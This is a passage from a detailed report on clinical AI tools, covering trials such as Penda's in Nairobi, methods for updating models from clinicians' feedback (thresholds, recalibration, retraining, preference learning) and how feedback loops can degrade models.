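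The trial therefore showed neither that the tool helped patients nor that it was useless. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They judged none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to be related to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

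The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* refers to this kind of result rather than to the trial's main outcome.

More concrete measures of treatment did not improve. Among patients with a fever, for instance, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and clinicians used antibiotics correctly about equally often in both groups. These groups were small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Most primary care patients also recover within two weeks even if their treatment is imperfect. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits in the first study, but treatment failed for about one patient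 in 50 in the trial, so most such errors probably had no visible effect within 14 days.

Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may have used version 2 during the earlier study. Korom and colleagues believe that such clinicians learned from it, which would have made the two groups more alike. The trial's funding was more independent than the earlier study's. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

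### Compliance or calibrated trust?

The fall in the left-in-red rate shows that clinicians complied with more of the tool's alerts. It would show better-calibrated trust only if the alerts they followed were right and they still rejected the wrong ones.

Most red alerts were probably right. In the trial, the panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In the first study, the colours also matched the physicians' ratings fairly well for diagnosis and treatment. The figures below combine both groups of clinicians.

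| Tool's final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

Clinicians would therefore usually have been right to take a red alert about treatment seriously. But a green tick didn't prove that treatment was sound, because a third of the visits with a green response on treatment contained a treatment error. For investigations, the colour had no detectable relation to errors, which occurred in about 30% of visits whether the response was green, yellow or red. A clinician with well-calibrated trust would give less weight to the colour for investigations, but all kinds of red alert count equally in the left-in-red rate.

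The rate also counts good and bad refusals alike. Suppose two clinicians each get 100 red alerts, of which 92 are sound and 8 are wrong. The first acts on 80 sound alerts and refuses all the wrong ones. The second acts on 72 sound alerts and all 8 wrong ones. Both leave 20 alerts in red, although the first has an over-reliance rate of 0% and the second 100%. A third clinician who acts on all 100 alerts, including the wrong ones, leaves none in red, which counts as a perfect score.

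Penda ranked clinicians on this rate, which gave them a reason to obey alerts they disagreed with. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If she was right, giving these patients the better treatment hurt her ranking. The clinicians whose rate fell to zero may have received only correct alerts, may have explained their reasons in the notes until the alerts cleared, or may have stopped refusing alerts that were wrong.

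Over-reliance was probably not the main problem at Penda. In the trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

Clinicians fully or partly followed the alert in at least 484 of the other 716 responses, so not all of these were outright refusals. At most 82 of those alerts were neutral or worse, so in at least 402 cases the panel objected to the response even though the clinician had at least partly followed a sound alert. The most likely reason is that these clinicians acted on only part of the advice. But the panel worked from written records, and the clinicians may have had good reasons for leaving out the rest, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

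This makes Penda's push for more compliance reasonable, and the lower error rates in the first study suggest that it did more good than harm. It is unclear whether clinicians also became better at spotting the tool's mistakes. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said that it improved their care, but a clinician who had learned to follow every alert could have said the same.

Penda could get a better answer by having physicians review a random sample of red alerts each month, then reporting the share of sound alerts that clinicians acted on and the share of wrong alerts they refused. Penda would have to calculate the second rate across the whole network because wrong alerts are rare. A review of 1,000 alerts would find about 42 wrong ones, and if clinicians refused half of those, the 95% interval for the refusal rate would run from 36% to 64%.

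## How can clinicians' feedback change a model?

Clinicians' feedback can change a model's behaviour or its objective. Behaviour is what the model produces for a given patient. Developers can change it by adjusting the alert threshold, the stated probabilities, a language model's prompt or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Penda, for example, rewrote GPT-4o's prompt and redefined the tool's red alerts after clinicians complained. The objective is what the developers built the model to predict or optimise, including how much each kind of error counts.

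A sepsis model can be wrong in its behaviour or in its objective. If it predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients and 10% of them develop sepsis, its behaviour is wrong, and data on outcomes can fix it. The objective is wrong if developers trained the model to predict which patients doctors will treat with antibiotics. More data would make it better at predicting prescriptions, but the model would still overlook patients whose sepsis doctors tend to miss.

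The table lists the main methods, starting with those that alter the model least.

| Method | What clinicians supply | What changes | When the objective changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the alert threshold | Complaints about false alarms or missed cases | The risk at which an alert fires | When the hospital revises how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm |
| Recalibration | Often nothing, because it uses patients' outcomes | The stated probabilities | Never |
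| Repairing alert rules or prompts | Override reasons, ratings and comments | Who gets advice, when and about what | When the new rule has a different aim, such as advice that clinicians will accept |
| Retraining on corrected labels | Corrected answers | The weights | When the corrections redefine what counts as a case |
| Learning from preferences | Choices between outputs, or edits | The weights | When clinicians' choices define what a good output is |
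| Learning a reward | Records of treatment decisions | The reward, and then the recommendations | Always |

### Moving the alert threshold

Someone has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before a deterioration alert fires. Let R be how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. For a patient with risk p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × R, and sending an alert has an expected cost of 1 − p. The alert is worth sending when the first cost is larger, which means when

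p > 1/(1 + R)

The threshold is 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 20% if it is four times as bad.

Clinicians' complaints about alerts are therefore evidence about R. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and nurses say that alerts for patients with a risk of about 15% are not worth answering. Among 100 such patients, 15 will deteriorate and 85 will not. Nurses who would give up the 15 correct alerts to avoid the 85 false ones are treating a missed case as less than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (85/15). The hospital had assumed nine times (90/10). If it raises the threshold to match the nurses' view, it changes the model's objective, even though the threshold is the only number edited.

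The hospital should not simply adopt the R that nurses' complaints imply, because nurses bear most of the burden of false alarms, while missed cases harm patients. Nurses may also be complaining because they are already treating most of the patients the system flags. In that case, alerts for those patients prevent little harm, so R should be low for them but not for others. Suppressing the alert once treatment has started would be a better fix.

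A hospital can also infer R from choices that clinicians make before a system goes live. In the Manchester chest X-ray trial, clinicians chose to give priority to X-rays with any of 32 findings instead of 18. By the trial's estimates, this added about 210 false priority marks for each extra cancer. They did not choose to use all 41 findings, which would have added about 1,200 more for each further cancer. These choices imply an R between about 210 and 1,200. This is far higher than nine because a false priority mark does little harm, as a radiologist just reads one X-ray sooner and some others slightly later.

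### Recalibrating the probabilities

The threshold formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Recalibration corrects them with a simple equation:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the old probability, p′ is the new one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number a raises or lowers every risk, and b widens or narrows the differences between patients. For an overconfident model, b is below 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%.

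Suppose 10% of patients with a stated risk of 20% have the event. If b stays at 1, a is logit(0.10) − logit(0.20), or about −0.81. This multiplies everyone's odds by 4/9, so a stated risk of 50% becomes about 31%.

Recalibration with a positive b leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly. But wrong probabilities seem to be the more common fault in ageing models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 reviews, cites one by Guo and colleagues on how well models perform over time. In Guo's review, studies reported worsening calibration more often than worsening discrimination, the ability to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

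Recalibration and a change in R can affect a ward's alerts in exactly the same way. In the example above, recalibration lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 10%. If the hospital recalibrates the model and keeps its threshold at 10%, alerts will fire for the same patients as if it had raised the threshold to 20% without recalibrating. The hospital would raise the threshold to 20% if it decided that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine. Nurses who complain of too many alerts may therefore have noticed that the model exaggerates risk, or they may disagree with the hospital about how bad a false alarm is.

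Outcomes can show which of the two explanations is right. If 10 of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% have the event, the 95% interval is about 5% to 17%, so the model overstates the risk at that level. If 20 of the 100 have it, the stated risk matches the observed rate and the dispute is about R. The hospital has to account for events that treatment prevented.

Epic's sepsis alert has been recalibrated and retrained on newer records, according to *Bridging the gap*, a paper on reviewing machine learning research. The changes followed poor results in independent evaluations, which compared predictions with outcomes, so this is not an example of clinicians' ratings or overrides improving a model.

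### Repairing alerts from override records

Override records can reveal alerts that reach the wrong person or arrive too early, faults that a new threshold or better probabilities won't fix. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1,500 pop-up alerts in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023. Just 11 of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Most of the alerts that the paper describes in detail follow fixed rules, but model-driven alerts can fail in the same ways.

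The team asked a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff why users rejected the most overridden alerts. The alert with the most overrides prompts doctors to check a patient's home medicines at admission. It fired about 303,000 times, and users overrode it 99% of the time. The panel explained that pharmacists do part of the check, and the alert fires when a doctor opens the record before the pharmacists have finished. Another alert prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fires because of old diagnoses in the patient's record, such as depression, rather than the reason for admission, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

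These faults have specific fixes, such as waiting for the pharmacist, but others don't. The panel attributed four of the eight most persistent problem alerts to regulatory requirements, so the hospital can't remove those alerts however often staff reject them.

One alert, which warns that a patient with an infection lacks the right isolation precautions, became much more frequent in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff linked the rise to a new policy at the Mayo Clinic, which had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The override count showed when and at which hospital the problem began, but the team needed the interviews to find the cause.

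Developers can misread an override even when the doctor records a reason for it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors were postponing the decision and may well have agreed with the advice. A developer who labelled all 742 overridden alerts as wrong advice would train the next version not to fire for patients who needed treatment.

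Comparing the cases that clinicians override with those they accept can reveal more than the reasons they give. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them clear some of these drugs slowly. Doctors in family and internal medicine overrode it 52% of the time, and emergency doctors 4%. Across all specialties, doctors overrode the alert for 60% of patients who had taken such drugs before and 4% of the rest. Family doctors may therefore override it more often because more of their patients have already taken these drugs, rather than because they are more careless or more tired of alerts.

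The alert could take earlier use into account, perhaps by showing a question about side effects instead of repeating the same warning. It should still appear, because a patient who has tolerated a drug so far may be harmed by it later.

Software can also learn from overrides automatically. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-hospital studies have shown it is feasible to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber usually responds. Users may not notice that the objective has changed from predicting which prescriptions are dangerous to predicting which alerts a doctor will accept. A doctor who wrongly ignores warnings about kidney damage would therefore see fewer of them.

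### Retraining on corrected labels

Some faults lie in the model's weights. A model that mistakes calcium deposits in the brain for blood will keep doing so wherever the hospital sets the threshold. Developers can collect examples of the mistake, ask clinicians for the right answers and train the model further on them. The training software compares each of the model's answers with the clinician's, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

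Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*, used radiologists' feedback to refine a model that outlines bleeding on head CT scans. From June to August 2024, two hospital sites in Oslo did urgent scans on 2,167 patients. The model produced a result in about three minutes, marked as not approved for clinical use. Radiologists identified false alarms and missed bleeds, and redrew the outlines where necessary. The developers then tested three versions of the model on 154 scans with bleeding and 150 without.

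| Version | Scans with bleeding added to the training data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 from a public collection | 79.2% | 80.7% | 0.873 |
| 2 | 152 from another public collection and 206 from local hospitals | 83.1% | 88.7% | 0.913 |
| 3 | 40 with radiologists' corrections from the trial | 90.3% | 89.3% | 0.949 |

Version 2 improved on version 1 because of scans unrelated to the trial. Only the step from version 2 to version 3 used the radiologists' corrections, and it raised the number of bleeds found from 128 to 139 of 154. Liu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the improvement from version 1 to version 3 to radiologists' feedback.

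Even that gain is uncertain. Radiologists made the 40 corrections during the same three months that supplied the test scans, and the paper does not say whether the developers kept the 40 corrected scans out of the test. If the test included them, version 3 may have found some of the 11 extra bleeds because it had already trained on them. Liu and colleagues also had a set of 70 scans with bleeding that they never used for training. On these, the corrections raised the number of bleeds found from 69 to 70. Version 2 had almost no room to improve on that set, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the larger gain.

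Forty scans could plausibly help this much. They included bleeds that earlier versions had missed, and a model can learn more from its mistakes than from 40 ordinary scans. They also came from the hospitals where the model was running, so they reflected those hospitals' scanners and patients. A more convincing test would use patients scanned after August 2024.

Retraining normally keeps a model's objective, but clinicians can change it through their labels, even if the training software stays the same. Liu and colleagues note that the smallest bleeds often pose no immediate threat. If radiologists stopped outlining those, the retrained model would learn to ignore them and detect only bleeds that need attention. A hospital therefore has to write down what counts as a bleed before it collects corrections. It also has to check the corrections, because the model would learn from wrong ones just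 as effectively.

### Learning from choices and edits

Many outputs of a language model have no single right answer for a clinician to supply. Two replies to a patient's message can both be accurate, and one can still be better. Developers can ask clinicians which of two replies they prefer, and use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of replies A and B, then

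P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. If clinicians prefer reply A to reply B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to reply C in 75 of 100, the model multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1 and predicts that they would choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

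In the original method, developers train a second model to predict these scores for replies that no clinician has seen. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its original version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no second model. It defines a reply's score as β × ln(probability of the reply now / its probability in the original model), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original version. If β = 1, the preferred reply is now twice as likely as it was originally and the rejected reply is half as likely, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred reply an 80% chance of being chosen over the rejected one. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability for as many pairs as possible.

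An edit can serve as a comparison too, because the clinician has replaced the draft with something she prefers. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft said that she might need to adjust her diet while on the drug, and a doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Comparing the two replies shows that the question was better, but not why. A model needs to be trained on many such pairs before it can learn the general lesson that it should ask before it explains.

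Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did the research behind that example in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*. They used 146,000 patient messages to a rural American health system, along with the clinicians' replies. In workshops, 13 primary care doctors and nurses helped them define eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and what to do if things get worse. They then trained three small language models in two ways, by having them imitate 144,000 past replies and by applying DPO to preference pairs, which they created using software agents designed to improve a reply on each theme.

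The table shows how often replies contained some of these themes, according to an automatic classifier.

| The reply contains | Clinicians | Untrained models | Trained on past replies | Trained on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
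| Advice in case symptoms change | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

Preference training made the models ask far more questions and offer fewer assessments. Imitating past replies also reduced the assessments, but it did not teach the models to ask questions. This may be because busy clinicians wrote the past replies, while paid clinicians wrote two of the three sets of comparison replies with the themes in front of them. The researchers and workshop participants decided before training began whether the models should aim to imitate the replies clinicians send or the replies they would ideally send.

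Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the effect on workload by comparing each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. They calculated the share of the draft that the clinician could keep and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and combined the two into one score. For example, if a ten-sentence draft and a four-sentence reply have two matching sentences, the shares are 20% and 50%, and the score is 29%. They interpret this score as the reduction in editing.

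On partly synthetic messages, the average score rose from 16% for the untrained models to 20% after preference training. On real messages, it rose from 10% to 14%, and training by simple imitation did equally well. The best preference-trained model reached 25% on the partly synthetic messages, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, which was given the themes in its prompt.

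These are estimates, because no clinician edited the drafts and the health system does not use the models for live messages. The benefit could easily be zero. A score of 25% means a doctor would have to change about 75% of the draft, and Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, told Dartmouth that changing that much might take longer than writing from scratch.

Clinicians also disagree too much for one set of preferences to suit them all. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 24%. Some clinicians add advice about what to do if symptoms change, while others think it burdens patients. If 60% of a group prefer to include it, the Bradley-Terry model gives such replies a higher score, and training makes them more common in everyone's drafts. The other 40% will have to delete that advice every day. Seegmiller and colleagues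 suggest adapting models to individual clinicians, which would reduce the editing but also reproduce each clinician's weaknesses, such as never asking about pregnancy.

### The AI Clinician and its objective

Preferences about wording matter less than the aims of a system that recommends treatment. The AI Clinician is a model for treating sepsis in intensive care, and its designers gave it one aim, to reduce deaths. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, describe how it works:

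1. It divides the records of past patients into four-hour blocks and sorts the blocks into 750 states, based on vital signs and laboratory results.
2. In each state, it can choose among 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.
3. It estimates the value of each treatment in each state, meaning the reward that would follow if the patient also received the best available treatment in every later block.
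4. It recommends the treatment with the highest value.

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to decide how to treat real past cases on a screen that showed the model's recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some relied on at least part of it in every decision. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying the rest. For example, a clinician might accept the fluids but wait before giving the vasopressor.

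Clinicians who keep reducing the recommended vasopressor dose may know that the model's estimates are wrong for certain patients, which retraining on better data could fix. Or they may be weighing something that the model's objective leaves out. Suppose that 80% of patients survive with treatment A, but half of the survivors need long-term dialysis. With treatment B, 78% survive and a tenth of the survivors need dialysis. A model that counts only deaths will recommend A, however much data it has. If the objective instead counts survival with dialysis as 0.9 of survival without it, A scores 76 per 100 patients and B scores 77, so the model will recommend B even though its estimates haven't changed.

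Developers can ask clinicians and patients for a figure such as the 0.9, or try to infer it from past treatment decisions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A common version extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many. It assumes that clinicians choose each treatment with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, then searches for the reward that makes the recorded decisions most likely.

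This method copies clinicians' habits. Suppose doctors in one unit give extra fluid to 80% of patients in a certain state and a vasopressor to the other 20%, because their old head of department taught them to. The fitted values will favour fluid by ln 4, or about 1.4, whether or not fluid helps, because the calculation uses only what doctors did and not what happened to their patients. A system that follows the inferred reward would recommend fluid to everyone in that state.

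The recorded choices also mix values with beliefs and constraints. A doctor may withhold fluid because she thinks it will harm the patient's lungs, because she accepts a slightly higher risk of death to avoid a ventilator, or because no nurse is free to set up the drip. The record is the same in all three cases, but only the second reason concerns what the model should aim for, and retraining the model to share a mistaken belief would make its advice worse. The kind of negotiation that Sivaraman and colleagues observed may be more informative, because the clinicians were thinking aloud and could say which part of the advice they rejected and why.

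### How often has live feedback changed a model?

Most research on updating clinical models has not involved live use. El Arab and colleagues cite a review by Rajagopal and colleagues that found the evidence for automated retraining came largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data. They also cite a review by Andersen and colleagues of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, only nine of which described methods tested or used in a clinic. In *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care*, 12 of 19 studies of systems for running and updating models tested them on an existing database. The three reviews probably overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

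Retrospective tests can show that a model trained on newer records predicts better on other records, but not whether busy clinicians will supply accurate corrections or how they will respond to the new version. Universities may also have little incentive to find out. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine rewards new models and proofs of concept, and should recognise retraining as scholarship too.

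Researchers have documented only a few cases of live feedback refining a model's behaviour. In Nairobi, clinicians gave fewer negative ratings after their complaints led to a new prompt, but Penda also made the tool faster during the same weeks. In Oslo, sensitivity rose after radiologists' corrections, but the test may have included the corrected scans. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which found only 18 empirical studies on what happens to models after development, describes another project, in which Cook and colleagues monitored user feedback and technical failures. Their responses included changing the rules that send scans to the software and replacing a model.

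None of these cases clearly shows live feedback changing an objective. The best examples of clinicians shaping objectives, the priority list in Manchester and the themes for patient messages, come from work before or outside live use. Changes during live use may be more common than publications suggest, because a hospital that raises a threshold after complaints has in effect chosen a new R but has little reason to publish that.

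A hospital could measure how feedback changed a model's behaviour by running the old version alongside the new one on the same new patients, without showing clinicians the old version's output. Any difference in accuracy would then be due to the update, not to a change in patients or staff. If the feedback changed the model's objective, this comparison wouldn't show which version is better, because each might be more accurate at its own task. Evaluators would have to randomly assign the two versions to different groups of clinicians and compare patient outcomes chosen in advance.

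## When does learning from feedback make a model worse?

Retraining can make a model worse when the model's advice has changed the data. Developers usually treat the outcome or diagnosis in a patient's record as the answer the model should have given. But a clinician who acted on the advice may have prevented or caused the outcome, or copied the model's mistake into the record.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

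Suppose a deterioration alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians respond to every alert, and treatment prevents half of these deteriorations, so 30 patients deteriorate. The alert's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, appears to have fallen from 60% to 30%, although the model is as good as before.

If developers retrain the model on these patients, it will estimate a 30% risk for similar patients. That is their risk when clinicians get an alert and treat them. To decide whether to send an alert, the hospital needs their risk without treatment, which is still 60%. If the alert threshold is 40%, the retrained model will not send alerts for these patients, and 60 of the next 100 will deteriorate instead of 30. Retraining on only those 100 patients would bring the alerts back, and the next round of retraining would remove them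 again. If the developers also keep the older records, the estimate will change more slowly but still end up below the risk without treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that clinicians may lose trust in a model when treatment prompted by its alerts prevents the outcomes it predicted. If 70 of 100 flagged patients stay well, 30 of them because of treatment, a nurse who took all 70 for false alarms would learn to trust the alert less than she should.

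Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced the effect with a published model in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with one set probability and then removed any bad outcome with a second. The model's AUC fell sharply as both probabilities approached 1, although its predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points produced relative errors of about 65% in measured precision and about 40% in measured sensitivity.

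This failure affects models that predict events that treatment can prevent. Models that read images are less prone to it, because nothing a radiologist does after a scan changes whether the nodule on it was cancer.

### How much damage does retraining do?

Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate the use of prediction models, varying how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the predictions. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If its specificity had been 80%, it would fall to between 49% and 73%, and false alarms would rise from 20 to between 27 and 51 per 100 patients who survive.

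In a second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity even though no clinician had seen its predictions. If doctors protect the kidneys of flagged patients and some of those patients survive as a result, a model trained on their records will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs of kidney injury are. Developers therefore need to know about every model in use at the hospital. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that the researchers want hospitals to track which patients a prediction has affected. An earlier theoretical paper, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), also found that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibrated probabilities.

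In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict deterioration on medical wards. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to judge how often an alert had prevented a deterioration. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

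The team then simulated retraining with a range of success rates. The simulation closest to the hospital's experience assumed that an alert prevents the outcome in 10% of the patients who would otherwise have it. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

This is much milder than most of Vaid's results, and the low success rate probably explains much of the difference. If treatment had prevented 10% of the 60 deteriorations in the example above instead of half, precision would have fallen only to 54%. An alert that helped prevent more deteriorations would corrupt its training data more. The Toronto results come from a conference poster, and the retraining was simulated. The success rate is also uncertain, because clinicians and chart reviewers could only estimate what would have happened without an alert.

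### Predictions that make themselves true

The opposite failure begins when clinicians withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate it with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%, and its model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these patients' records, the prediction falls to 0%.

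The hospital's records would at least partly correct the deterioration alert, because they would show patients deteriorating after it stopped firing. The ECMO model would get no such correction, because none of these patients would receive ECMO. Even if ECMO improved enough to save a third of them, the records would never show it.

This information is lost even when the prediction is right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who would have died even with ECMO loses little by not getting it. But her record looks the same as that of a patient ECMO would have saved, so nobody can use it to test the rule.

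van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most.

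Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group are alive after six months. Under the new policy, the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors, but the fast-growing group has only 20. Twenty more patients have died, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because growth rate now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly.

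The proof assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital now treats only one of them, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment then changes for only one group, so the AUC rises if this widens the gap between the groups' outcomes and falls if it narrows the gap. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital now reserves it for those with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. The table shows what a change in AUC means for patients under these assumptions.

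| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Patients were harmed | Patients benefited |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Patients benefited | Patients were harmed |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Patients benefited | Patients were harmed |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Patients were harmed | Patients benefited |

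The radiotherapy example is in the first row and the deterioration alert is in the last. A hospital that withdraws every model whose AUC falls would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the deterioration alert.

A second theorem shows that if a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies (that is, it is calibrated) both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not improved any treatment decision. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. In the alert example, the observed frequency fell from 60% to 30% because the alerts worked. In a real hospital, other changes could hide this effect. For example, if sicker patients started arriving at the same time, the frequency might stay at 60% even though the alerts were helping.

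Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only as a rough check on models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation. In numerical experiments with treatment effects of ordinary size, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiments used no patient data, so it remains unknown how often this happens in practice.

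They also suggest that successful treatment might partly explain poor results such as those of the Epic sepsis alert, which missed two-thirds of cases, but it could account for only part of the shortfall. Treatment would have to prevent five out of six flagged cases to make an alert that catches 75% of cases appear to catch only a third. Few hospitals publish the figures needed to check this. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review, found only three studies that reported a model's accuracy after it was introduced. Accuracy improved in one and fell markedly in the other two, but readers can't tell which hospitals should worry unless they know how treatment changed.

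### Mistakes that become labels

Clinicians can also corrupt the training data by accepting a model's wrong advice. Suppose the model reads 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show bleeding. It marks 90 of the real bleeds and wrongly marks 90 other scans. Radiologists find all the real bleeds but accept half of the false marks, so they report 45 bleeds that do not exist.

If developers use these reports as labels, 45 of the 145 bleed labels will be wrong. An audit using the same labels would put the model's precision at 75% (135 of 180 marks), when it is 50%. Retraining on these labels would make the model more confident in the mistakes the radiologists accepted.

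Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated a similar process using about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them each year up to 2019 and tested each version on the following year's patients. They assumed that whenever a model wrongly predicted death, clinicians would move the patient to palliative care and the patient would die, so every false alarm was recorded as a death in the data for the next round of training.

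The size of the damage depended on the developers' choices:

- **Threshold:** The threshold with the best initial balance of precision and sensitivity gave a false-positive rate of 19%. Models with a stricter threshold and a rate of 9% performed better on average after 2002.
- **Complexity:** At a false-positive rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple regression model. The network was the better of the two when no errors entered the labels.
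- **Old data:** In tests of how often to update, frequent updates did more damage if developers discarded older records, because corrupted labels then made up more of the training data.

Correcting labels worked better than tightening the threshold. One model had a 20% false-positive rate, and half of its errors became training labels. It deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all became labels. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while correcting labels at random also removes some errors the model made with high confidence.

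The simulation was deliberately a worst case, because doctors don't let a patient die every time a model predicts death. In the bleeding example, radiologists rejected half of the false marks, about as often as the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment rejected wrong advice. The simulation is better evidence about which choices slow the damage than about how fast a real model would decline. Adam and colleagues also point out that a silent trial can't detect this problem, because clinicians never see the advice.

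### Who sends feedback, and about which cases?

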